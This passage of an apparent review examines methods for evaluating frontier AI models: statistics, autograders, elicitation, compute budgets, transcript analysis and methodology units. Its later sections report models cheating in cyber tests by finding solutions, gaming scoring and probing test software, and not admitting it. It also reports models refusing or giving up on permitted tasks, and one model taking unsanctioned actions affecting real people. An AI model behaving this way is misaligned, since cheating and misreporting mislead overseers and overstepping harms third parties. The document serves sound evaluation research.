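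Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, because a very high score from ten tasks is often partly luck. But it also makes a model that really is exceptional at one skill look more ordinary, and this effect is stronger when there is less data. That is awkward for an institute looking for dangerous abilities, so evaluators should report the raw score next to the pooled one.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on three cases. The first is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score at roughly two thirds, midway between the two domain scores. Evaluators could have got nearly the same number by averaging those two scores, but the hierarchical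 model adds a wide interval around it, which is appropriate when only two domains represent general ability.

The second case compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and HiBayES hardly changed the conclusions. Conventional tests found GPT-4o better on two of the benchmarks, and the HiBayES results pointed to the same two.

The third case is the most relevant to agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA's 165 tasks, generally ten times per task, and varied how much reasoning two of them could do. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly because it can't easily account for so many tasks that an AI model always passes or always fails. They used a Beta-Binomial model instead, which gives each task its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, and it predicted the data better.

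The Beta-Binomial and the design effect both correct for correlation between runs of the same task. If the Beta distribution has mean *p* and concentration φ, that correlation is 1 / (φ + 1). A correlation of 0.5 means φ = 1, which makes the distribution U-shaped, with most tasks' success rates near 0% or 100%.

The GAIA analysis also found that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 except on hard tasks. Part of the paper's evidence is that its full model beats a simpler one without reasoning effort. But the simpler model also lacked the Beta-Binomial part, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, and the estimated effects are better evidence.

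The paper advises treating two AI models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other, which seems wrong for safety work. With ten runs, an interval can be so wide that it contains almost anything, so two models could count as equivalent only because there is too little data to tell them apart. A safer method is to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference between the models falls within that range.

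### The choice of prior

HiBayES is Bayesian, so it needs a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues answer the common complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that evaluators have to state them openly, so others can criticise them. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking, before fitting the model, that the priors imply sensible results.

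The prior matters more when there is less data. In the first two cases, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), or only about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. With thousands of answers, the data easily outweighed this prior, and the two domains came out 37 points apart, but ten results might not be enough to outweigh it. In the web security example, a spread of 2.5 points instead of 10 would cut the estimate from 69% to 61%, even though the model had succeeded nine times out of ten.

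An institute that copied those settings into a small agent test could therefore hide the result it was looking for. Basing the prior on a model's predecessor carries a similar risk. Evaluators need less data when the new model resembles the old one, but the prior pulls the estimate down when the new model is much more capable. A methodology unit can guard against both problems by rerunning the analysis with a wider prior and reporting any conclusion that changes.

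### Correcting an autograder

All these calculations assume that each result is correctly scored. When an autograder does the scoring, evaluators also have to allow for its mistakes. They need two numbers: its sensitivity, the share of good answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it rejects. The pass rate it reports is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

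Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 80% and the autograder passes 55% of a model's answers. Solving for the true rate gives

(0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 50%.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because dividing by 0.70 widens a margin of ±12 points to ±17. The error rates are also estimates. If humans have marked 100 bad answers to measure the specificity, its interval runs from about 72% to 88%, which alone could put the corrected pass rate anywhere from 44% to 55%. The error rates may also differ for a new model, whose wrong answers may be more persuasive than its predecessor's.

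The correction works worst for rare successes, which are often what an institute cares about most. This autograder reports a success rate of about 21% if the model truly succeeds 2% of the time, and 20% if it never succeeds. No realistic amount of human marking would establish the specificity accurately enough to tell these apart with confidence, so it is better to have a person check every pass.

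Having an autograder rate the same item repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ratings correlated at between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten of them were worth between one and two independent ratings. The design effect again explains this. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent ratings. Yet *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that analysing an autograder's raw scores without any correction is still common practice.

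*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, July 2025), a framework from AISI, covers graders that give marks, say from 1 to 10, rather than a pass or fail. It proposes a single regression that explains each mark by which grader gave it and which AI model wrote the answer. Evaluators can add other terms, such as the length of the answer. They can then use the same data to estimate both how good the AI models are and how the graders behave.

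The regression assumes that a grader places each answer on a continuous scale of quality, and that cutpoints divide this scale into the ten marks. It also estimates the cutpoints, so it can allow for the step from 5 to 6 being a much bigger improvement than the step from 9 to 10. An ordinary average treats the two steps as equal.

Dubois and colleagues work through five questions with an imaginary researcher and simulated marks:

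- Does the autograder mark differently from a human? In the simulation it was stricter.
- Does it favour answers from its own family of models? There were signs of this, but the intervals overlapped.
- Do autograders as a group differ from humans as a group? They gave lower marks on average.
- Do graders disagree more about some questions than others? They mostly did not, although some questions were harder.
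- Does the autograder prefer longer answers? It did, regardless of their quality.

The most useful result comes from the fourth question. The graders mostly agreed about which answers were better, but the autograder gave lower marks throughout. A standard measure of agreement between them came out below zero, which would normally suggest that the autograder was useless. Agreement rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness.

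Evaluators should treat these two kinds of disagreement differently. Random disagreement averages out over many answers, but a constant difference in strictness does not. That difference largely cancels when evaluators compare two AI models marked by the same autograder, but not when they compare one model with a fixed danger threshold. An autograder's preference for long answers is worse than strictness because it can change the ranking of models.

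The framework's data are simulated, so its results show that the method can recover biases its designers put in, but not how common those biases are in AISI's autograders. The framework also treats human marks as the standard, so it can't detect errors that the humans share.

### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

AISI's optstop, a tool that Pilditch introduced in August 2026, is designed to avoid unnecessary runs. Evaluators normally fix the number of runs in advance, so they keep repeating tasks after the outcome is clear.

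As results come in, optstop fits a hierarchical model and calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability if the model and prior are right. By default, it stops sampling when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It applies this kind of rule both to repeats of one task and to a whole group of tasks. A fallback rule ends sampling when the interval has practically stopped shrinking. If neither rule is met, the evaluation runs to its full budget, according to AISI.

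Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three types of score at low, medium and high performance. Each had about 200 questions with ten repeats. He ran every evaluation in full and recorded where optstop would have stopped it. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. Stopping early would have changed scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

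Stopping early can bias a result if the decision to stop depends on the score. A tester who stops as soon as a model looks good will overrate it. The main rule in optstop uses only the width of the interval, but that width depends on the score, since intervals are narrowest near 0% and 100%. A string of early failures therefore lowers the estimate and makes the tool more likely to stop. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing 50 independent attempts in a row.

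When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop applies a safeguard that multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval has to be narrower than one point. The main experiment never triggered this safeguard because its lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. Across the nine settings, he found that stopping early caused almost no average bias (0.03 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.3).

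A Bayesian would say that the reason for stopping doesn't matter, because the conclusion depends only on the data and the prior. But that conclusion is only as reliable as the statistical model. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to limited samples rather than to a fault in the model. A tool that stops when an interval is narrow enough will sometimes stop too soon if its intervals are too narrow.

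The savings also come from large question sets rather than small agent tests. In the example of 40 tasks with five runs each, the 97% interval would be about 11 points wide even if the evaluators cared only about those 40 tasks. They would need roughly 900 runs to reach the 5-point limit, so the main rule would save nothing. In the setting with the largest saving, optstop stopped after 54 of 2,000 runs, so at least 146 of the 200 questions were never asked. Skipping questions is fine for estimating an average, but it is a bad idea if one of them is the only test of a particular dangerous skill.

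AISI suggests trying optstop on finished evaluations first, then running it alongside a full evaluation, and only then allowing it to stop runs. For an institute with a short access period, adding tasks is probably the best use of any savings.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

Evaluators cannot use any of these methods to check whether they set up the right test. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks under a tight limit on computation and would solve 75% with a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that such limits change measured ability. With 40 tasks and five runs each, the interval runs from 48% to 72% and narrowly misses the higher figure. With 1,000 tasks, it runs from about 58% to 62%. The larger test measures the limited agent more precisely, but evaluators who treat the result as a measure of what the agent can do will underestimate it with more confidence.

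Statistical methods have the same difficulty with construct validity. A hierarchical model can efficiently combine results from 40 tasks on undefended networks, but those results contain no information about networks with defenders. The analysis can sometimes flag an oddity, such as a task that strong AI models fail and weak ones pass, and a person then has to find out whether the task is broken. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide to the wider design of such tests.

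A good interval is also useless if readers look only at the central estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* leaves open whether users would ignore uncertainty when making decisions even if the statistics were well calibrated. An institute could test this for its own briefings by showing officials the same result with and without the interval.

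## Bringing out what a model can do and checking what it did

A precise test result can still mislead. The model may have failed because the testers gave it a poor prompt or too little computation, or it may have passed without using the ability they wanted to measure. Better elicitation addresses the first problem, and reading transcripts helps with both.

### An elicitation experiment, step by step

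Testers have many ways to raise a model's score without retraining it. They can tell it to plan before acting, give it a command line, pick the best of several answers, or have copies of it criticise each other's work. They usually also build a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would.

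The protocol is a checklist from the Science of Evaluations team, which spent two months standardising how AISI's teams run these experiments. Lessons from one model or task often did not apply to the next.

Suppose AISI's cyber team thinks an agent would break into more simulated networks if the prompt told it to write a plan first. The team needs a baseline, so it starts by running the same model on the same tasks with the existing prompt. If it used last year's results instead, it couldn't separate the effect of the new prompt from that of a new model. The team also chooses its statistical analysis and runs a small pilot, which should expose major faults, such as a tool that cuts off long outputs, before they spoil hundreds of runs. After fixing these faults, it tries the prompting techniques that might help. Finally, it writes up every change, including those that had no effect, in a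 standard format so that the chemistry team doesn't waste a week on the same idea.

The checklist also includes avoiding data leakage, which here means letting knowledge of the test tasks influence the choice of prompt. Tuning prompts on development tasks and testing them on separate ones removes the luck in picking the best of several scores. It also exposes overfitting, where a prompt suits particular tasks too closely. Suppose the team notices that agents overlook backup files and adds an instruction to check them. Success on the development tasks rises from 40% to 60%, because the specialists who built those networks often hide things in backups. On new tasks built by other specialists, it rises from 40% to 45%. The five-point gain is the better estimate of how much the prompt would help an attacker.

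Test tasks are fresh only for the first test. If the team sees the 45%, rewrites the prompt and tests again, it has started to fit the prompt to the test tasks as well. An institute with few tasks also loses precision by keeping two sets. In the earlier example of 40 tasks with five runs each, setting aside half of the tasks for development would widen the margin of error from about 12 points to about 17. A team could instead develop its prompts on public hacking challenges and save all its secret tasks for the test, but the prompts might then suit the wrong kind of task. The checklist also covers this mismatch.

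An agent will still fail some test runs for trivial reasons, and the team has to decide which failures it may correct. METR's guidelines of March 2024 (METR, 2024) allow testers to repair a spurious fault, such as a tool crash, and repeat the run, or even count the run as a success. If a failure reflects a real weakness, the guidelines call for testers to try hard to overcome it on the development tasks but accept any failures that remain in the test. Correcting only failures can raise a score but never lower it. That upward bias is probably appropriate in a test for dangerous abilities, but deciding what to correct gives testers a lot of discretion, so they should record each correction.

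AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts of its checklist as evolving norms. In July 2026 NAAIMES included elicitation experiments in its guidance for third-party evaluators because existing documents needed to be more specific about them.

### How much computation to allow

Testers also have to decide when to stop an agent that hasn't succeeded. Most set a limit on tokens or steps to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, the exact limit rarely mattered much, because agents that didn't succeed early tended to lose track of what they had tried.

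AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that larger budgets helped more with models released from November 2025 onwards than with earlier ones. AISI allowed its agents 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps, which were 10 to 50 times the usual limits. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when allowed more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took about twice as much extra budget as the one before. A single run still cost only about $10 on average, and never more than $60.

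AISI's fuller study came in June. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They compared the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
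|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

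The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The study also reused cyber results for ten models on 71 tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI explains the pattern by saying that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, whereas an agent answering a medical question has no such check.

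The apparent size of the gain depends on the starting budget. In *More compute, more capability*, its summary for a wider audience, AISI writes that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the tiny gains in the table because some published tests of these benchmarks already allow well over a million tokens. But readers of the summary alone might conclude that all existing software tests badly understate what models can do, a conclusion for which the full study offers little support.

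The study's scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and got credit if any was right. In half of the attempts, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one answer added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it, so part of the gain came from guessing again. The feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but much less realistic for a question that only an expert could mark. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but the effect of larger budgets remained.

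### The apparent speed of progress

A limit on computation also changes how fast models seem to improve. AISI tracks cyber ability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

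The difference is so large because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. In both AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens needed rises roughly in proportion to human time, or a little more slowly. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

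Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. This is only a rough illustration, because the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover slightly different periods and rest on a small number of models. But a government planning its cyber defences would want to know that the estimated pace depends on the token budget used in the test.

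Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be doing larger tasks, or using more computation relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Higher spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming uneconomic. AISI's results look mostly like larger tasks. At an illustrative $100 an hour, an expert would charge $1,400 for 14 hours of work, compared with at most $60 for one of AISI's runs in March, so a criminal could easily afford the larger budget.

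An agent that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, describes a model that hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, apparently because the model was spending its tokens unproductively.

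Testers therefore need to see how the score changes with the budget. METR (2026) suggests in a note on measuring ability that a raw score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but that the measure should account for spending if the returns are high. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking when a larger budget stops enabling a model to complete new tasks.

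Long evaluation runs are expensive, so researchers are looking for ways to predict their results from short ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that a statistical model could distinguish successive generations of AI models using only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most to an institute looking for dangerous abilities.

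### What a pass rate hides

A pass rate shows how often an agent failed but not why. In October 2025, the AI Security Institute published an analysis of why agents failed, based on 6,390 transcripts. The transcripts came from nine models from two unnamed developers, which attempted 71 of the institute's private hacking tasks ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. As expected, newer models did better, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

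Staff read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then measured how often the problems they found occurred. The worst case was model B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were refusals. It entered most of these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Another model, B5, refused in about 10% of its attempts, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

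Other models gave up after trying for a while. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models used 20% to 60% of their messages to declare the task impossible, ask for help or tell the user what to do. Three models also called a tool in fewer than three quarters of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for one in every message. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to high.

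AISI could not say how many more tasks these models would have solved without the faults, but a simple correction shows how large the effect could be. If a model succeeds on 20% of all its attempts but refuses 30% of them, it succeeds on 29% of those it does not refuse. That figure is an accurate estimate of its success rate without refusals only if the refused tasks were no harder than the rest, so it is better to fix the refusals and run the tasks again.

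Transcripts can also explain a surprising ranking. On Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a gap of 11.4 points in a rerun. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of its runs and the older one on 29%, and the prompt gave no time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one led by 7 points. Leaving out the slow tasks may have favoured the newer model, and Transluce makes the software used for the diagnosis. Still, the difference in time-outs is large enough to cast doubt on the original ranking.

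Two agents with the same pass rate may also differ in ways that matter for safety. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives the examples of an agent that takes disruptive actions and one that misreports its progress.

### Reading transcripts with software

The October study relied partly on a language model to label messages. Asking one question about each of 90 transcripts of failed attempts cost about £30. At that rate, asking it about all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100, which is affordable for one question but adds up quickly when testers have many.

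AISI and Meridian Labs, a software developer, then built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduced it in February 2026. Its basic unit is a scanner, a function that reads part of a transcript and returns a result such as a label. Some scanners search for a phrase, and others put a question to a language model. Ready-made scanners look for refusals, attempts to call unavailable tools, and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. CAISI, the American centre, helped shape the tool's features and contributed to the accompanying paper, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

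That paper sets out seven steps. Evaluators define a purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, narrow the question, design a scanner, validate it and use the results. To validate a scanner, they compare its labels with the labels people gave to a sample. One person is enough to label an objective question, such as whether the agent wrote valid code, but judging whether an output was harmful may take several people, because they may disagree.

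Validation is hardest for rare behaviour. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a certain fault, and a scanner catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the sound ones. It will flag 90 faulty transcripts and 198 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. People can discover this by reading the flagged transcripts. The ten faulty transcripts it missed are much harder to find, because they are among about 9,700 unflagged ones. A random sample of 100 of those would most likely contain none.

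CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a sensible way to use models to review transcripts for cheating. The centre starts by having the reviewer models flag too much, since people can discard false alarms later. It has several models review each transcript and uses their disagreements to find unclear rules. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI showed them the intended solution.

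Scanners can also overfit, so a team that adjusts a scanner until it agrees with people on one set of transcripts needs to test it on another. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses separate development and test sets for detecting tool failures, guessing and problems with answer formats. In its October 2025 study, AISI only spot-checked its scanners, so its figures for models that gave up are less certain than its figures for refusals, which it could confirm by searching for fixed phrases.

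Labels alone are not enough for longer runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on Inspect Scout that turns one long transcript into an interactive report. The tool divides the run into phases and shows them on a timeline, along with token use and any work the agent delegated to other agents. Each label links to the passage it is based on. The paper applies the tool to an AI research task in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens. The agents mostly did operational work and wrote up a paper, with little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. A score for the finished paper would probably not have revealed that.

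The user of such a tool chooses the categories, their definitions and the model that applies them, and different choices could lead to a different account of the same run. Transect stores the categories and definitions in a reusable file, but the user specifies the model and analysis settings separately, so another evaluator needs all of these to repeat the analysis. Evaluators can run several judge models and compare their labels, but the *Transect* paper explains that agreement shows only that a label is reliable, not that it is valid, because the judges may all make the same mistake. Establishing validity usually requires comparing the labels with an expert's own reading.

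### When a model passes by cheating

Broken tools and refusals usually make a score too low, while cheating makes it too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. AISI's use of the word does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. Common forms include searching the internet for the solution, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

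AISI found that all five models it examined tried to cheat, and that this happened in all of its cyber capability evaluations, although no prompt had encouraged cheating. According to AISI's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

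The order of the models is less certain than the general finding. If all the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would be about three standard errors. But if the runs include repeats of the same tasks, with a design effect of 3 as in the earlier example, the gap shrinks to less than two standard errors. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and it thinks the way developers train their models matters more.

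AISI used a language model to monitor for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor misses some, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Two simpler methods were less useful. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was no better as evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. Testers therefore have to check what a model did as well as how it explained it.

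These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. A more capable model, however, could cheat in ways that reviewers don't recognise.

CAISI had already measured successful cheating. It searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and published the results in December 2025. NIST gives the share of runs in which a model got credit for a solution because it cheated:

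| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Finding the solution | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Finding the solution | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gaming the scoring | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Gaming the scoring | 4.8% |

The first three rates are too small to change most conclusions, but the last is not. If a model's reported success rate on CVE-Bench were 20%, cheating at this last rate would account for nearly a quarter of its successes.

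AISI's rates of 8% to 14% and CAISI's much lower ones are not evidence that cheating became more common in 2026, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes, on different tasks and with different models. They also define cheating differently. CAISI counts any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, even if the model broke no stated rule. CAISI was partly responsible for the cheating it found, because its instructions for Cybench didn't tell models that they couldn't look up solutions, and its instructions for CVE-Bench didn't say they had to use the specified flaw.

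Other evaluators have found larger effects. CAISI's *Background* to the study reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are available. It also describes work in which Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more, contrary to AISI's result. The impossible tasks may explain part of the difference, because a model can pass them only by cheating, whereas a capable model can solve many ordinary tasks honestly.

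Testers also have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. Suppose an agent passes 100 of 200 runs, 20 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 50% if the testers accept those 20 runs, 40% if they count them as failures and 44% if they leave them out. The 40% may be too low, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it. If the testers still have access to the model, the best option is to close the loophole and repeat the runs. If they don't, they should say which rule they used.

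### The ceiling and ordinary use

Closing loopholes can make a test less realistic. A real attacker can search the internet, so an agent without internet access may do worse in a test than it would in a real attack. CAISI runs its coding tests offline, while its cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit approved sites. The AI Security Institute (AISI) went further and gave agents internet access with the developers' protective filters switched off, to measure their maximum capability. It has tightened that access since the incident it reported in August 2026, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

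Tests like these are meant to find the most that a skilled and determined user could get out of a model. Most people instead write one plain prompt, leave the safeguards on and accept the first answer. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In those cases, crediting the best answer shows what the model could produce, but a patient who read only the last answer would have got a worse one.

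The way testers combine repeated attempts has a similar effect. AISI's 55% figure in the October 2025 study was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a task has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. This measure is reasonable when the concern is an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it would be a poor guide for a company that wanted to rely on the same model to check its own network.

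The right measure therefore depends on which kind of user the testers have in mind. According to AISI's protocol, malicious users differ in their prompting skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. For a well-funded group, testers should use large budgets and their best scaffold. For a beginner, small budgets and simple prompts are more informative because they show how easily someone could get dangerous help. As tokens become cheaper, beginners will also be able to get results that now require a large budget.

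The highest score testers obtain is only a lower bound on the model's best possible performance. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for all their models and expect that more elaborate methods could produce higher scores. A report should therefore state the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts behind each score.

Confusing the two kinds of measurement is especially easy when comparing models. If an institute tests a new model with 50 million tokens and compares the score with an older model's at 2.5 million, it will exaggerate the improvement. If it keeps the old limit for both, it may miss much of what the new model can do that the older one couldn't. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets, which requires rerunning older models while they are still available.

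## Whether dedicated methodology staff improve evaluations

Nobody appears to have measured whether having a methodology unit improves an AI safety institute's evaluations. The case for having one rests on indirect evidence: examples from AI testing in which methodological work changed a result, the findings of outside reviewers, and the experience of a medical journal, an audit office and a measurement laboratory. This evidence is fairly persuasive in showing that good methods matter and that reviewers with statistical training find faults that others miss, but it is much weaker in showing that these people need their own team.

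### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared the number of errors in an institute's reports before and after it set up a methodology unit, or between an institute that has such a unit and one that doesn't. Institutes don't publish the error counts that either comparison would need. The AI Security Institute gives no figures in its agenda for how often its Science of Evaluations team finds a serious fault or what happens when it does.

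Even with such figures, a before-and-after comparison at AISI would be hard to interpret. Its technical staff grew from about 30 to over 100 in two years, while the models it tests went from answering questions to working alone for hours. Whatever the methodologists did, its reports may have improved because staff gained experience, or got worse because the tests became harder. A comparison with CAISI would have to allow for CAISI's budget, which is about one-eighth of AISI's, and its decision to stop publishing results.

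*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AISI with five other arrangements for governing AI, such as the EU's AI Act and the American regulation of medical devices. It covers six political qualities, including legitimacy and accountability, but not the accuracy of test results. Rost assigned all the ratings alone and offers the patterns as hypotheses, because six cases are too few to separate the effects of institutional design from those of more capable AI. Anyone comparing methodology units would have the same difficulty, with even fewer cases.

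Some of the evidence is opinion. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey about independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that several American states want to license. Respondents thought that combining these bodies with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as using the bodies alone. But few such bodies are operating yet, so their answers were mostly predictions.

### Who made the corrections

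Methodological work has certainly changed results in AI testing. Larger token budgets, for example, raised AISI's estimate of the longest cyber tasks that the best models can usually complete from about 2 hours to 14. But the people who made such corrections worked in quite different settings:

| Finding | Who produced it | Separate methodology unit in an institute? |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents failed hacking tasks because they refused or gave up | AISI's Science of Evaluations team | Yes |
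| Models tried to cheat in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations | AISI's Red Team | No |
| Cheating inflated scores on CVE-Bench | CAISI | No |
| Related questions made margins of error too small | A researcher at Anthropic | No |
| Time-outs distorted a ranking on Terminal-Bench | Transluce, which makes analysis software | No |

Only one of these five findings came from a methodology unit inside an institute, so such a unit is clearly not the only way to get good methods. However, all five came from people who had time to study the testing itself instead of hurrying to deliver the next result. The examples therefore support giving some staff protected time to work on methods, but they provide little evidence on whether those staff should also sit in a separate team.

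Published examples are also a biased sample, because a methodologist who confirms that a result was right usually has nothing to publish. AISI's HiBayES paper is a partial exception, since one of its reanalyses left the conclusions almost unchanged. Without more null results of this kind, nobody can estimate even roughly how often careful review changes an evaluation.

Having a methodology unit does not prevent serious failures. AISI's Science of Evaluations unit already existed when AISI ran the cyber test that led to its August 2026 incident report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. This is only weak evidence against the unit, which is responsible for the quality of measurement, not the security of test environments.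 But a methodological check of the tasks could well have caught the misconfigured prompt that helped cause the incident.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

The best documented case of a separate reviewer checking evidence about AI safety comes from outside government. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, which explain why Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

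Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument that the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. The three METR researchers thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

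This review was useful even though it overturned no conclusions, because a government would want to know why the risk is low. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but if it is low only because the models are limited, the government can't rely on that conclusion after the next large improvement.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none to their conclusions.

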